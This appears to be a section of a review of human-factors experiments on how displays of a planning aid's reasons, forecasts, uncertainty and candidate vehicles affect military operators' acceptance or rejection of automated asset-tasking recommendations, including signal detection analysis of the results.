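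The new screen moved the explanations off the map into a separate area below it, with text and sliding bars. It showed the weight the agent gave to each of four criteria: time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. A short text gave reasons for both plans, including that one aircraft, the Hawk, was the fastest available. The forecast showed how well each plan should do on each criterion and included a sentence about which vehicle would arrive first. The uncertainty text named information the agent lacked, such as how long a search for a man would take, and then gave the assumption the agent had used instead, in this case that the search would be quick.

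This is closer to a contrastive explanation than the first screen, because an operator could compare Plans A and B criterion by criterion. It also shows the weights, which an operator needs in order to notice that the agent's priorities differ from the commander's. An assumption is also easier to check than a bare statement of doubt. For example, someone who has read that the missing man knows the area and is hiding can see that the search will not be quick.

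Published accounts differ on which versions the students saw. According to the 2020 article, the first version showed only the map and routes, the second added reasons, and the third added uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, all three versions included reasons, the second added forecasts, and the third added the uncertainty of those forecasts. The effect of adding reasons can be measured only in the 2020 description, while the 2018 description is the only one that allows the effect of forecasts to be separated from that of their uncertainty. Both accounts report that students performed best with the most detailed version, did not report a significantly higher workload, and took longer to decide.

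Mercado and colleagues had found no delay. The second screen held more text, and students had to look away from the map to read it. Either could explain the difference between the two results, but the experiments don't show which did. The 2018 review cites another experiment that found a delay, by Helldin and colleagues, on classifying targets. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved both trust and performance but made decisions slower and the work harder. It seems safer to treat Mercado's result as the exception and to expect that reading an explanation takes time.

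Stowers and colleagues call the extra time small. Whether it is small in use depends on how many recommendations an operator reviews and how fast they arrive. Ten extra seconds on each of 300 assignments (both figures invented) would add 50 minutes. A staff with a 30-hour planning block could spare that, and it would probably be worth it if it caught one bad assignment. An operator retasking an aircraft while a target is moving might not have the ten seconds. Bhaskara lists time pressure among the conditions that future experiments should examine.

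In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier evaluation of the redesigned screen, students also appeared to find the screen less usable when it showed uncertainty, although they performed better. Bhaskara reports that the screen with forecasts but no uncertainty got the highest usability scores, and the one that added uncertainty got the lowest. Students in the first experiment had rated the two fuller screens about equally, and both above the basic one. A team that chose a design by asking users which they preferred might well have dropped the version people made the best decisions with.

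### When more information stopped helping

Two other projects used the SAT model or its ideas, and neither found that showing uncertainty helped. Their tasks did not involve choosing assets, but their findings suggest why the IMPACT result may not apply to every display.

In experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The simplest message gave only the recommendation. A second version added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the fog report, such as one hour. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the message gave the reason. When it also gave the report's age, they accepted about as many as they did with no reason.

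This casts some doubt on the suggestion that a system such as SAM should show the date of every record it used. The problem is probably that a report's age doesn't tell the operator what to conclude from it. An hour-old report of fog may mean that the fog has gone or thickened. The uncertainty text in IMPACT identified which part of the plan was in doubt, and the later version also gave the assumption. A date on a camera's record would probably be more useful with a note of the consequence, for instance that the camera may no longer work and the task has no other source of images.

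Wright and colleagues then repeated the experiment with information about both routes on the map. Giving reasons no longer helped overall. When reasons were present, participants who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others, and the reasons seemed to harm the more complacent participants. The students in IMPACT also had information about both alternatives but did benefit, so that information can't fully explain why reasons stopped helping here.

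The Autonomous Squad Member project used a simulated robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers. Participants watched its display but did not accept or reject plans. They understood the robot's reasoning best, predicted its next state best and trusted it most when the display showed reasons and forecasts. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that operators' trust did not increase further when the interface showed uncertainty. Showing uncertainty can still be worthwhile if the purpose is to help people refuse bad advice, the one thing it clearly improved in Mercado's experiment. The Autonomous Squad Member task could not measure that effect because participants had no advice to accept or refuse.

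*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. It found a general benefit for people who respond to an agent's proposals, with no added mental workload, although results varied by task and type of agent. An earlier review that it discusses noted that researchers had interpreted the SAT levels differently. For example, the third version of Mercado's screen and the third version of the robot's display are both labelled "level 3", but only one showed uncertainty. Telling a designer to "provide level 3" is therefore of little use. Designers also have to decide how to word the agent's reasoning. *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2023) examined how agents should "speak their minds".

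### What the students had that planners may lack

The students could catch every error because they had the information that exposed it. They received four short messages before each mission, and half of them mattered. The messages did not depend on the screen, so the comparison between screens is still valid, but they limit what the result means for planners. The experiments show that an explanation can help people apply what they already know to a plan, but not that it helps them notice a fact they were never given, such as the pilots' missing qualification in the F-35 example. Planners may also have received the decisive fact hours earlier, among hundreds of others.

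The agent's explanations were always accurate, though its facts were incomplete. According to Bhaskara, this accuracy is why Mercado and colleagues expected no change in trust in the agent's analysis. Neither experiment tested how people respond to an explanation based on a false record, like SAM's entry for the broken camera. The agent was also simulated, so the results show how people use good explanations, but not whether a working planner can produce them.

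An agent that is wrong three times in eight also keeps people alert. Researchers use such high error rates because they need enough wrong plans to measure how often people catch them, but nobody would buy a planning system that failed so often. The 2018 review notes that highly reliable systems encourage automation bias, as do inexperience and heavy workload. If a system failed only once in a hundred plans, its operators would have much less reason to read the uncertainty text. The correct-rejection rate of 81 percent is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate what operators would catch in service.

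Finally, Mercado's students chose between only two plans, and whenever A was wrong, B was right. They only had to find a fault in A, and never had to judge whether B was good. This ruled out one case in Chen and colleagues' table of outcomes, in which the agent is wrong and the operator rightly overrides it but makes another mistake. By contrast, when eight vehicles can take a task, an operator who rejects the first still has seven to compare. The IMPACT interfaces for trained military personnel also let the operator revise the constraints the agent used and ask for more of its rationale, which the students couldn't do.

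## Showing one, four or eight candidates: the Vehicle Comparison Tool

The students in the IMPACT experiments had only two plans to compare. When eight vehicles can do a task, the display's designer has to decide how many to show. An operator who sees only the recommended vehicle can't tell what the others offer, but showing all eight on four criteria gives the operator 32 values to take in. Researchers funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested showing one, four or eight vehicles with a display called the Vehicle Comparison Tool.

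### Reading the plot

The tool is a parallel coordinates plot. It has side-by-side vertical axes, one for each criterion. Each vehicle has a coloured line that crosses every axis at that vehicle's value. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) describe a 2015 version in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, a US Army technical note. That version put every criterion on a scale from 0 to 100, and people could compare particular values across plans faster with it than with a chart or matrix.

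Suppose the plot shows the three eligible aircraft from the reconnaissance task, with higher always better. A's line starts at the top on time (0.9), drops to the bottom on fuel (0.4) and stays lowest on detectability (0.5). C's line starts at the bottom and finishes at the top. B's line runs between them on all three axes. The lines for A and C cross between time and fuel, so neither aircraft is better on both. If one line lay below another on every axis, no set of positive weights could put the lower vehicle ahead, and the operator could rule it out. The plot also shows that B wins by coming second on every axis, which can't be seen from its score of 0.68 alone.

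It doesn't show the weights, so it can't explain by itself why B leads A by 0.01. The scale can also mislead. If three vehicles would burn 10, 10.1 and 10.2 gallons of fuel and the axis runs from the worst candidate to the best, their lines spread from bottom to top and a trivial difference looks decisive. Perelman and colleagues avoided this in a similar plot for comparing the routes of a robotic vehicle. They divided each route's value on a criterion by the lowest value among the routes. The gap between two routes is then their difference as a share of the lowest value, so 10.1 gallons would appear 0.01 below 10, and 20 gallons would appear 1.0 below. They also added a column for each route's overall score.

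A plain table may work just as well as a parallel coordinates plot. *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* compared parallel coordinates with tables and grids of scatterplots by having people choose holiday packages. All three did about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with tables. The plot's advantage in looking up particular values may therefore not extend to making the whole choice.

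### Eight vehicles in thirty seconds

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) first tested four displays on tasks with eight possible vehicles. The displays showed either the vehicle worth the most points, the four worth the most points, the best vehicle on each of the four criteria, or all eight. The single-vehicle display was significantly less effective than the other three, none of which was clearly the best. Participants had unlimited time and could look up any vehicle that was not on the plot, which may have hidden some differences between the displays.

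The team's second experiment, also published in 2019, added a 30-second limit for each choice, along with simulated agents that ranked the vehicles. Twelve employees at a US Air Force base took part. In each trial, which represented 480 minutes, they worked through tasks with labels such as "Task 1". A vehicle was worth 10 to 60 points for quality, took 15 to 45 minutes, burned 5 to 22 gallons of fuel and had a 5 to 60 percent chance of detection. If the enemy detected it, the participant got no points for the task. Participants lost 25 simulated minutes each time they refuelled or missed the 30-second limit. The researchers asked them to give equal importance to achieving a high score, avoiding detection, avoiding fuel violations and meeting every time limit.

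Under these rules, the vehicle worth the most points can be a poor choice. In the researchers' example, one vehicle is worth 25 points, takes 16 minutes and has a 50 percent chance of detection, while another is worth 10 points, takes 5 minutes and has a 17 percent chance. On average, the first earns 12.5 points, or about 0.8 a minute, and the second earns 8.3, or about 1.7 a minute.

Agent A ranked the vehicles on all four criteria, while Agent B used quality, time and fuel but ignored detection. Participants completed two trials with each agent on each of three displays, which plotted the agent's top vehicle, its top four or all eight. A line of text always named the top vehicle. Participants could always bring up the values for all eight by moving the mouse over the screen, so the displays differed only in what people saw first.

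| Measure | One candidate | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose | Slowest | Fastest | About 3 seconds slower than with four |
| Reported workload | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| Score | Lower than with four, under Agent B | No reliable difference from eight | No reliable difference from four |
| Detections under Agent A | Fewer than with eight | Fewer than with eight | Most |
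| Participants who preferred it | 0 | 7 | 4 |

(The twelfth participant preferred four candidates with Agent A and eight with Agent B.)

Showing a single candidate added work instead of saving effort, because participants kept moving the mouse to find out about the other seven. The researchers allow that a single candidate might do better if operators had several jobs at once or even less time, since they might then just trust it.

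Scores may have been lower with one candidate from Agent B because the agent left out a criterion and its top choice was not always the best vehicle. In a sample task from the experiment, Agent B put vehicle E first, while Agent A, which used all four criteria, put F first. F was also among Agent B's top four, so a participant who saw four candidates could still find it. Similarly, if the system in the reconnaissance task ignored detectability and kept the other two weights in proportion, Aircraft A would beat B by 0.713 to 0.675. A screen that showed only A would hide the aircraft that wins when all three criteria count.

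The detection results are more puzzling. The researchers expected more detections with Agent B, but the clearest increase came with Agent A when the plot showed all eight vehicles. They suggest that participants watched for detection risk with Agent B because they knew the agent ignored it, and that they were less careful with Agent A, especially when the plot was crowded. That may be right, but the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and it rests on 12 people. Luck also affected the count, because the program drew a random number after each choice and even a cautious choice could end in detection. Each participant made only about 29 choices per combination of agent and display, so the average detection risk of the vehicles they chose would have been a steadier measure. The increase is therefore weak evidence against showing eight candidates.

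The researchers had told participants what Agent B left out, and participants could still look up each vehicle's chance of detection. The results for Agent B therefore show only how people cope with a known gap when the missing information is available. Operators in service may not know that a system ignores something. If its designers never thought of a criterion, the plot will probably omit it too.

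### Knowing the criteria but not the weights

Participants chose the agent's top vehicle in only about 35 percent of tasks, though choosing at random would have matched it in 12.5 percent. The researchers point out that a match may be a coincidence and does not prove that the participant relied on the agent. They did not classify recommendations as right or wrong, so hits and correct rejections can't be counted.

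Matches were more common when the plot showed only Agent A's top vehicle than with any of Agent B's displays. The researchers suggest that time pressure, rather than trust in the more thorough agent, explains this. Participants may have spent so long looking up the other vehicles that they clicked on the recommended one as time ran out, to avoid the penalty. If so, a display can raise acceptance just by making the alternatives slow to check.

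Participants did not rate their trust in the two agents differently, although only one agent used all the criteria. Several complained that the agent gave too much weight to fuel. Participants knew which criteria each agent used, but not the weights or any thresholds it applied. Many compared the recommendation with their own choice and tried to guess why the two differed. Without the weights, they couldn't tell whether the agent weighted the criteria differently than they did or had missed something. The second IMPACT screen showed the weights, which would fit easily beside each axis name on a plot.

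A plot can help people work out which criteria a planner used. Perelman and colleagues showed ten civilian employees of the Army Research Laboratory routes on a map and asked whether the planner had taken into account ease of movement, electronic threats, explosive threats or all three. Participants judged 44 routes from the map alone and then the same 44 with a plot beside the map. They did about 16 percent better with the plot, and nine of the ten improved. Since everyone used the plot second, practice may account for some of the gain. The Air Force participants already knew the criteria and still wanted the weights, so working out the criteria is only part of the problem.

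### One proposal in a helicopter cockpit

Results for the single recommendation were more favourable in a German study with military pilots. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, put pilots in a helicopter simulator at the Bundeswehr University Munich, commanding three unmanned aircraft. During each mission, other units asked to use one of the aircraft. The pilot had to choose which to send and fit the request into the existing plan.

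A planning agent could generate workable solutions and rate them. Roth and Schulte designed three ways of presenting these:

- **Alternatives:** the pilot sees a range of workable solutions without their ratings.
- **Selection:** the pilot sees the best solution for each of the three aircraft.
- **Proposal:** the pilot sees only the best-rated solution, and can confirm it or ask for a different aircraft or a different place in the schedule.

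Ten pilots, averaging almost 2,500 flight hours, each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. They had alternatives in two missions, a proposal in two and no help in two. Roth and Schulte did not have time to test the selection. At an unannounced point in each mission the simulation froze, and the pilots marked on an empty map where they thought the unmanned aircraft were. They also drew an area around each position to show how unsure they were.

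| Measure | No help | Alternatives | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (no help = 100) | 100 | 71 | 66 |
| Error in locating the aircraft (no help = 100) | 100 | 97 | 125 |
| Area of uncertainty (no help = 100) | 100 | 79 | 130 |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |

Roth and Schulte describe the results as trends that did not reach statistical significance. Pilots responded faster with either form of help, though part of the gain may come from the controls, since planning without help meant using buttons that were far apart. Pilots reported the least workload when they were given a proposal, but they also had the poorest idea of where their aircraft were. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a solution and the reasons for it better when they have had to work it out themselves. That would matter if the plan later went wrong and the pilot had to change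 it quickly.

A single recommendation was therefore the fastest option in Munich and the slowest in the Air Force experiment, but the two screens were quite different. The Munich pilots saw the proposed solution and its expected effects on the map, and could confirm it at once if it matched what they had in mind. The Air Force participants saw one line on a plot meant for comparison, and had to look elsewhere for anything to compare it with. When the Munich pilots had alternatives, they switched through them and the map changed each time, whereas a plot shows all the candidates together. The extra workload in Munich may have come from that switching rather than from having a choice.

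Roth and Schulte measured performance by response time, not by the quality of the plans. A pilot who quickly confirmed a poor proposal would have done well on that measure, so the study can't show whether alternatives help pilots notice a bad recommendation.

Another way to keep pilots involved is to have them choose before the system gives its answer. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the same university, tested this with eight fighter pilots who set the direction and fuze for simulated attacks. Either the system filled in the settings, or the pilots did and the system criticised any it could improve. The system was set up to give bad advice on 4 of the 24 targets in each mission. Pilots were faster with ready-made settings and attacked 94 percent of the targets that had a workable solution,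 compared with 89 percent with criticism.

Pilots said they noticed the system's errors more clearly when it criticised their own settings than when it gave them ready-made ones. But when its advice was bad, they submitted three wrong settings with criticism and one with ready-made settings, too few to show which method is better. Some pilots deliberately entered wrong settings to make the system reveal its own. A planner who had to name an aircraft before seeing the recommendation could do the same.

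### Choosing what goes on the first screen

For a choice among about eight vehicles, showing three or four candidates first seems sensible, with the recommended one clearly marked. In the Air Force experiment, participants chose fastest with four candidates and could still see what they would give up by taking the recommendation. Fouse, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning*, found a similar preference among 22 users of a planner for launching and recovering military assets from commercial ships. The users tried one layout that lined up the figures for many plans and another that gave more detail on each. They wanted to pick out the best two or three plans easily and then compare those in depth. Moving between the layouts took effort, so Fouse and colleagues proposed combining them on one screen.

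The number of candidates shown need not be fixed. In extra trials without a time limit, the Air Force participants could switch between one, four and eight candidates. They chose four more often with Agent A and eight more often with Agent B, and almost never chose one. Nine of the 12 wanted to keep the ability to switch. A button that shows every candidate makes sense with eight vehicles, but not with the thousands of options that software generated in the Air Force's later DASH experiments.

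Showing the four highest-scoring candidates is simplest, but they may be nearly the same. If three identical aircraft at one base lead the ranking, the operator effectively sees one option three times. Roth and Schulte designed their untested selection method to avoid this. They reasoned that a pilot who rejects a solution probably dislikes something about it, and that a close copy would probably have the same fault. Showing the best solution for each aircraft guarantees at least one difference between the options. For a larger fleet, showing the best candidate of each type or from each base would do the same.

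Behymer and colleagues' display of the best vehicle on each criterion also produces variety, but it can leave out the recommended one. In the reconnaissance task, it would show A for time and C for fuel and detectability, but omit B because B isn't best on any criterion. A safer rule would start with the recommended candidate and its closest rival, then add whichever candidate does best where the recommended one is weak. For the bridge, that gives B, A and C. None of these experiments tested such a rule, or algorithms designed to find plans that differ from one another.

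A concept from the German Aerospace Center offers one way to divide the rest of the information between what is always visible and what appears on request. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a fighter cockpit display that shows two alternative plans beside the current one. For each plan, the pilot always sees an expected success rate, bars for risk and for compliance with the mission's objectives, and coloured icons for matters such as timing. Details such as engine status appear only on request. Fighter pilots helped develop the concept but have not yet evaluated the finished display.

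Pilots should be able to find out easily how the tool calculates its overall success rate. The sample screen shows 60 percent compliance, 80 percent risk and a 40 percent success rate. That rate would fit a simple average of 60 and 20 (100 minus the risk), but Ernst and colleagues say only that it is the sum of the two measures. If it is an average, a pilot could easily misread it as a probability.

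The display can leave out exact values until the operator asks for them. Most of the Air Force participants liked to point at a criterion and see the values for all eight vehicles, listed from best to worst. Only one preferred to point at a vehicle and see its four values. The weights should stay on the first screen because people who had only the list of criteria kept asking for them. The reasons for excluding assets such as Aircraft D can appear after a click, as long as the first screen shows how many were excluded so that the operator knows to look.

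## Whether reasons help operators catch bad advice: the Western Australian experiments

A fuller display helped people refuse bad advice in the IMPACT experiments, but the Vehicle Comparison Tool experiments couldn't show whether it does. Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since studied the same problem in a series of experiments with many more missions per person, and their results are less encouraging. When the screen showed how the system had reached its advice, people usually accepted more of the good advice but refused bad advice about as often as they did without the explanation.

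### The task

In each mission, participants chose the better of two unmanned vehicles to search an area. A map showed each vehicle's route and three figures: its travel time, how easily others could discover it, and its fuel use. Lower was better on all three. The screen also showed the weight of each figure for that mission. Weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent made the choice easy because it depended mostly on one figure. With weights of 45, 45 and 10, participants had to compare the vehicles on two figures.

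Four symbols on the map stood for conditions such as rain or traffic. A symbol on a vehicle's route changed one of that vehicle's figures by a stated amount, and participants could ignore any symbol that was on neither route. Each mission therefore had a right answer, and the screen showed all the information needed to find it.

A recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. When it was wrong, it had missed a condition on a route or miscalculated the condition's effect. For example, it might add only 10 minutes for a condition that added 14. In some missions it made this kind of mistake but still recommended the right vehicle, because the mistake was too small to change which one ranked first. Participants who found an error therefore had to judge whether it affected the choice of vehicle, as a planner would on learning that the fuel figure for Aircraft B was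 slightly off.

### Fuller reasons, same number of errors caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report an experiment with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions and had 25 seconds for each choice. The recommender was right in 75 percent of missions, and the researchers told the students that it was "only reasonably reliable".

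Each student spent 100 missions with a low-transparency screen and 100 with a high-transparency one. The low-transparency screen showed only how much weight the recommender gave each quality, with taller table rows for heavier weights. The high-transparency screen also marked which vehicle the recommender rated better on each quality, and added bar charts of the recommender's arithmetic. Each chart showed a symbol for every condition the recommender had counted, the amount it had added or subtracted, and the final figure. If the recommender had missed a condition, that condition's symbol was absent.

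| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (*c*; negative means inclined to agree) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct choice | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(The article's summary table has the two hit rates the wrong way round, but its detailed table and its statistical tests agree on the order given here.)

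Every difference was statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. In 100 missions, students made about 82 or 83 right choices with the low-transparency screen and 86 or 87 with the high-transparency screen. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct plans that they would otherwise have refused.

The students also completed 20 practice missions without a recommender. They chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time and took about 14 seconds. Advice with the low-transparency screen therefore saved them time but did little to improve their accuracy. When the advice was wrong, they chose correctly less often (72 percent) than they had in practice. The comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice, and because missions with wrong advice always contained a condition that mattered, which may have made them harder. But it suggests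 that wrong advice sometimes led students away from an answer they would have found alone.

One possible reason the charts didn't help the students catch more errors is that a missing symbol is easy to overlook. The students had to compare the chart with the map to notice it. The chart also put a green border around the vehicle that the recommender rated better, even when that rating was wrong, and a chart based on a mistake looked as neat and definite as a correct one.

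### Sensitivity and bias

It may seem odd that students got better at telling right advice from wrong without refusing more of the wrong advice. The explanation lies in two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. Bias (*c*) measures how inclined they are to agree, whatever the quality of the advice. The formulas are

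*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of correct recommendations the person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose an operator accepts 84 percent of correct recommendations and 16 percent of wrong ones. Their sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and their bias is 0. The table shows how these invented results could change.

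| Change in the operator | Hits | Correct rejections | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| More inclined to agree | 93% | 69% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 89% | 89% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Better at telling, and somewhat more inclined to agree | 93% | 84% | 2.5 | −0.25 |

The last row resembles the Western Australian results. Better discrimination should have raised correct rejections, but the students also became readier to agree, and the two effects cancelled out when the advice was wrong. When the advice was correct, both effects raised hits.

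Operators can be right to lean towards agreeing. If advice is right three times in four and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the bias that produces the most correct choices is ln(1/3) divided by *d′*. For the high-transparency screen that is about −0.51, so the students, at −0.39, were if anything slightly too reluctant to agree. If accepting a wrong recommendation is three times as bad as refusing a correct one, the best bias is zero. A commander who could lose an aircraft by following bad advice, but only ten minutes by refusing good advice, would want operators to be far more sceptical than the students were.

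### Why confidence labels made no overall difference

About half of the students (67 of the 131) also saw a label showing whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. They learned in training that these labels meant 60 and 90 percent confidence, and the labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 recommendations labeled "highly" confident were right, as were 30 of the 50 labeled "somewhat" confident.

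| Label | Hits | Correct rejections | Time for a correct choice | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds | 4.2 |

Students used the labels, taking longer over advice marked "somewhat" and refusing it more often, whether it was right or wrong. But the labels didn't make them better at finding errors, since sensitivity was almost the same with labels (1.98) as without them (1.99). Each label appeared in half of the missions, so the extra caution on one half roughly offset the extra trust on the other. In every 100 missions, students with labels refused about 18 of the 25 wrong plans (about 15 of the 20 marked "somewhat" and 3 of the 5 marked "highly"), and students without labels also refused about 18.

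On missions with the "somewhat" label, students rejected 74 percent of wrong plans with the low-transparency screen and 75 percent with the high-transparency one. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had thought the label might prompt students to study the reasons more closely, which would make the high-transparency screen more useful on those missions, but they found no sign of this.

The uncertainty display in Mercado's IMPACT experiment did help students catch wrong plans, perhaps because it showed which part of the plan was in doubt. An operator can't tell from "somewhat confident" which part to check. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

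Labels have worked better elsewhere. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice in flight, in which a continuously updated display of the system's confidence made pilots less likely to follow bad advice. But that system's low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could do well by always refusing it, and some did. The same strategy would have made students less accurate in Western Australia, where the "somewhat" advice was right more often than not. A student who accepted everything marked "highly" and refused everything marked "somewhat" would have been right in 65 missions out of 100, compared with 75 for one who accepted everything.

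Graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a definite one, have also helped people who were doing another job at the same time. A busy operator may have more use for a quick signal of when to check. Two other studies, by Bartlett and McCarley, found that showing the level of certainty in an aid's advice did not help people use the aid better, whatever the format.

A planning system's confidence can also be wrong. In the F-35 example, software with no record of the pilots' missing qualification might report high confidence, and the label would make the operator less careful with a plan that needed checking. Even with accurate labels, students accepted about a third of the wrong plans marked "highly confident".

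### Experiments that disagree

Transparency has had better results in some experiments with similar tasks and worse results in others. Bhaskara, Loft and colleagues (2021) found that it made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) found that it made people better at this, mostly at accepting correct advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared a screen that gave the recommender's final figures with one that also showed how it had calculated them.

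| Experiment | Hits with more transparency | Correct rejections | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) | – | Fell | Fell |
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | Rose from 88% to 94% | No reliable change | – |
| Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) | Rose | Little of the benefit | Rose |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) | Rose from 86% to 91% | No reliable change | Rose |

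(A dash marks a measure for which no comparable result is given. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the recommender's information was accurate.)

None of these experiments explains why Bhaskara's result was worse than the rest, but the design of the display may have mattered. Gegoff and colleagues used symbols and simple charts, and they point out that other studies mostly relied on text, which takes longer to absorb. Their participants made correct choices in 13.5 seconds when the screen showed the calculations and 18 seconds when it showed only the final figures. The screens that slowed students down in the second IMPACT experiment contained much more text. A direct test would compare the same reasons shown in words and in symbols.

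*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) later pooled the group's own experiments. Across six of them, more transparency increased hits and sensitivity, saved time, reduced workload and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the advice and had no reliable effect on correct rejections. A broader meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found that transparency made people faster and more accurate but more dependent on the automation. Between 65 and 90 percent of the advice in the pooled experiments was right or nearly right, and relying more on such advice will usually improve the total score even if people catch no more errors.

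Gegoff's 2023 experiment also tested how a recommender's reliability affects the use of reasons. Its 193 participants worked with a recommender that was right in either 65 or 90 percent of missions. When the screen showed only the final figures, participants accepted correct advice less often from the less reliable recommender. When it showed the calculations, they accepted correct advice about equally often from both. Being able to check each recommendation seems to have stopped them from rejecting good advice just because the system had often been wrong before.

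Seeing the calculations did not protect participants from the opposite error, accepting wrong plans. Participants who saw them refused 65 percent of the more reliable recommender's wrong plans, about the same as the 67 percent refused with only the final figures. With the calculations, participants refused 76 percent of the less reliable recommender's wrong plans. The evidence for this difference between recommenders is tentative, because the overall statistical test found no clear effect of reliability on correct rejections, and the more reliable recommender gave each person at most 12 wrong plans. But the difference is consistent with people checking a system less when it is usually right.

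### Giving information without a recommendation

If people stop thinking once they have a recommendation, the system could withhold it, as the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that a recommendation followed by an explanation gives people too little reason to engage with either, and that the system should instead help them weigh the options they are considering by presenting the evidence for and against each. In the bridge task, an operator who favoured Aircraft A would see the evidence in its favour, that it arrives soonest, and the evidence against it, that it burns more fuel and is easier to detect. They would see the same kind of evidence about B and C, and the system would not mark any of the three as best.

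In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea by separating the information from the recommendation. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was right 82.5 percent of the time. About a third of the students saw no extra information, a third saw charts of the system's final figures, and a third saw charts that also included the calculations. After each mission, students who had charts said whether the information in the charts was accurate.

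Overall, students chose the right vehicle in 89 percent of missions with a recommendation and 85 percent without one. Among students who had a recommendation, those with charts did significantly better than those without, choosing correctly 91 percent of the time. The charts made no significant difference when there was no recommendation, and students who had them chose correctly 86 percent of the time.

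The evidence that information helps only when a recommendation comes with it is weak. The charts' benefit was significant only with a recommendation, but the difference between the benefits with and without one was not significant (*p* = 0.28). The experiment does count against Gegoff and colleagues' initial prediction that charts would help more when people had to decide for themselves.

Students examined the charts slightly better without a recommendation, judging the accuracy of the information correctly in 94 percent of missions, compared with 93 percent when they had one. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than one mission in 60. It supports Miller's view that recommendations discourage scrutiny, but in this task the recommendation helped students more than the reduced scrutiny hurt them.

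This was only a partial test of Miller's proposal. The charts showed the system's figures for both vehicles, but the student had to work out the reasons for and against each. There were also only two options and one right answer, which the recommender could calculate from the same numbers the student had. Miller's approach should help more when the operator has information that the system lacks, such as a change in what the commander wants. But it would be hard to use for a whole air tasking order, because nobody has time to weigh the evidence for every aircraft that could take each of several hundred tasks. It might suit the few assignments that a planner wants to question.

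Students in this experiment took 14.2 seconds to make a correct choice without charts, 19.9 seconds with charts of the final figures and 15.7 seconds with charts that included the calculations. To check a final figure, a student has to redo the sum, but when the chart shows each step, the student only has to compare the steps with the map. Leaving out the calculations to keep the screen simple may therefore slow operators down.

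### Letting operators choose how much to see

Another way to encourage people to study the reasons is to show the reasons on request. Someone who chooses to see an explanation may read it more carefully than one that is always on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using a recommender that was right 80 percent of the time.

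In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then either received a screen chosen for them or picked the low- or high-transparency screen themselves. When they had the choice, they picked the high-transparency screen in 39 percent of missions, and more often for missions they had rated as difficult. In the second experiment, which had 88 students, missions with a choice began on the low-transparency screen, and students could bring up the reasons at any time with one click. They did so in 43 percent of these missions.

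Students were no more accurate when they could choose between the fuller and simpler screens than when they always had one or the other. In the first experiment, they also reported a higher workload when they could choose. An earlier study by another team found that people who could ask for information decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. Those who could ask for the fuller information did so in 68 percent of trials.

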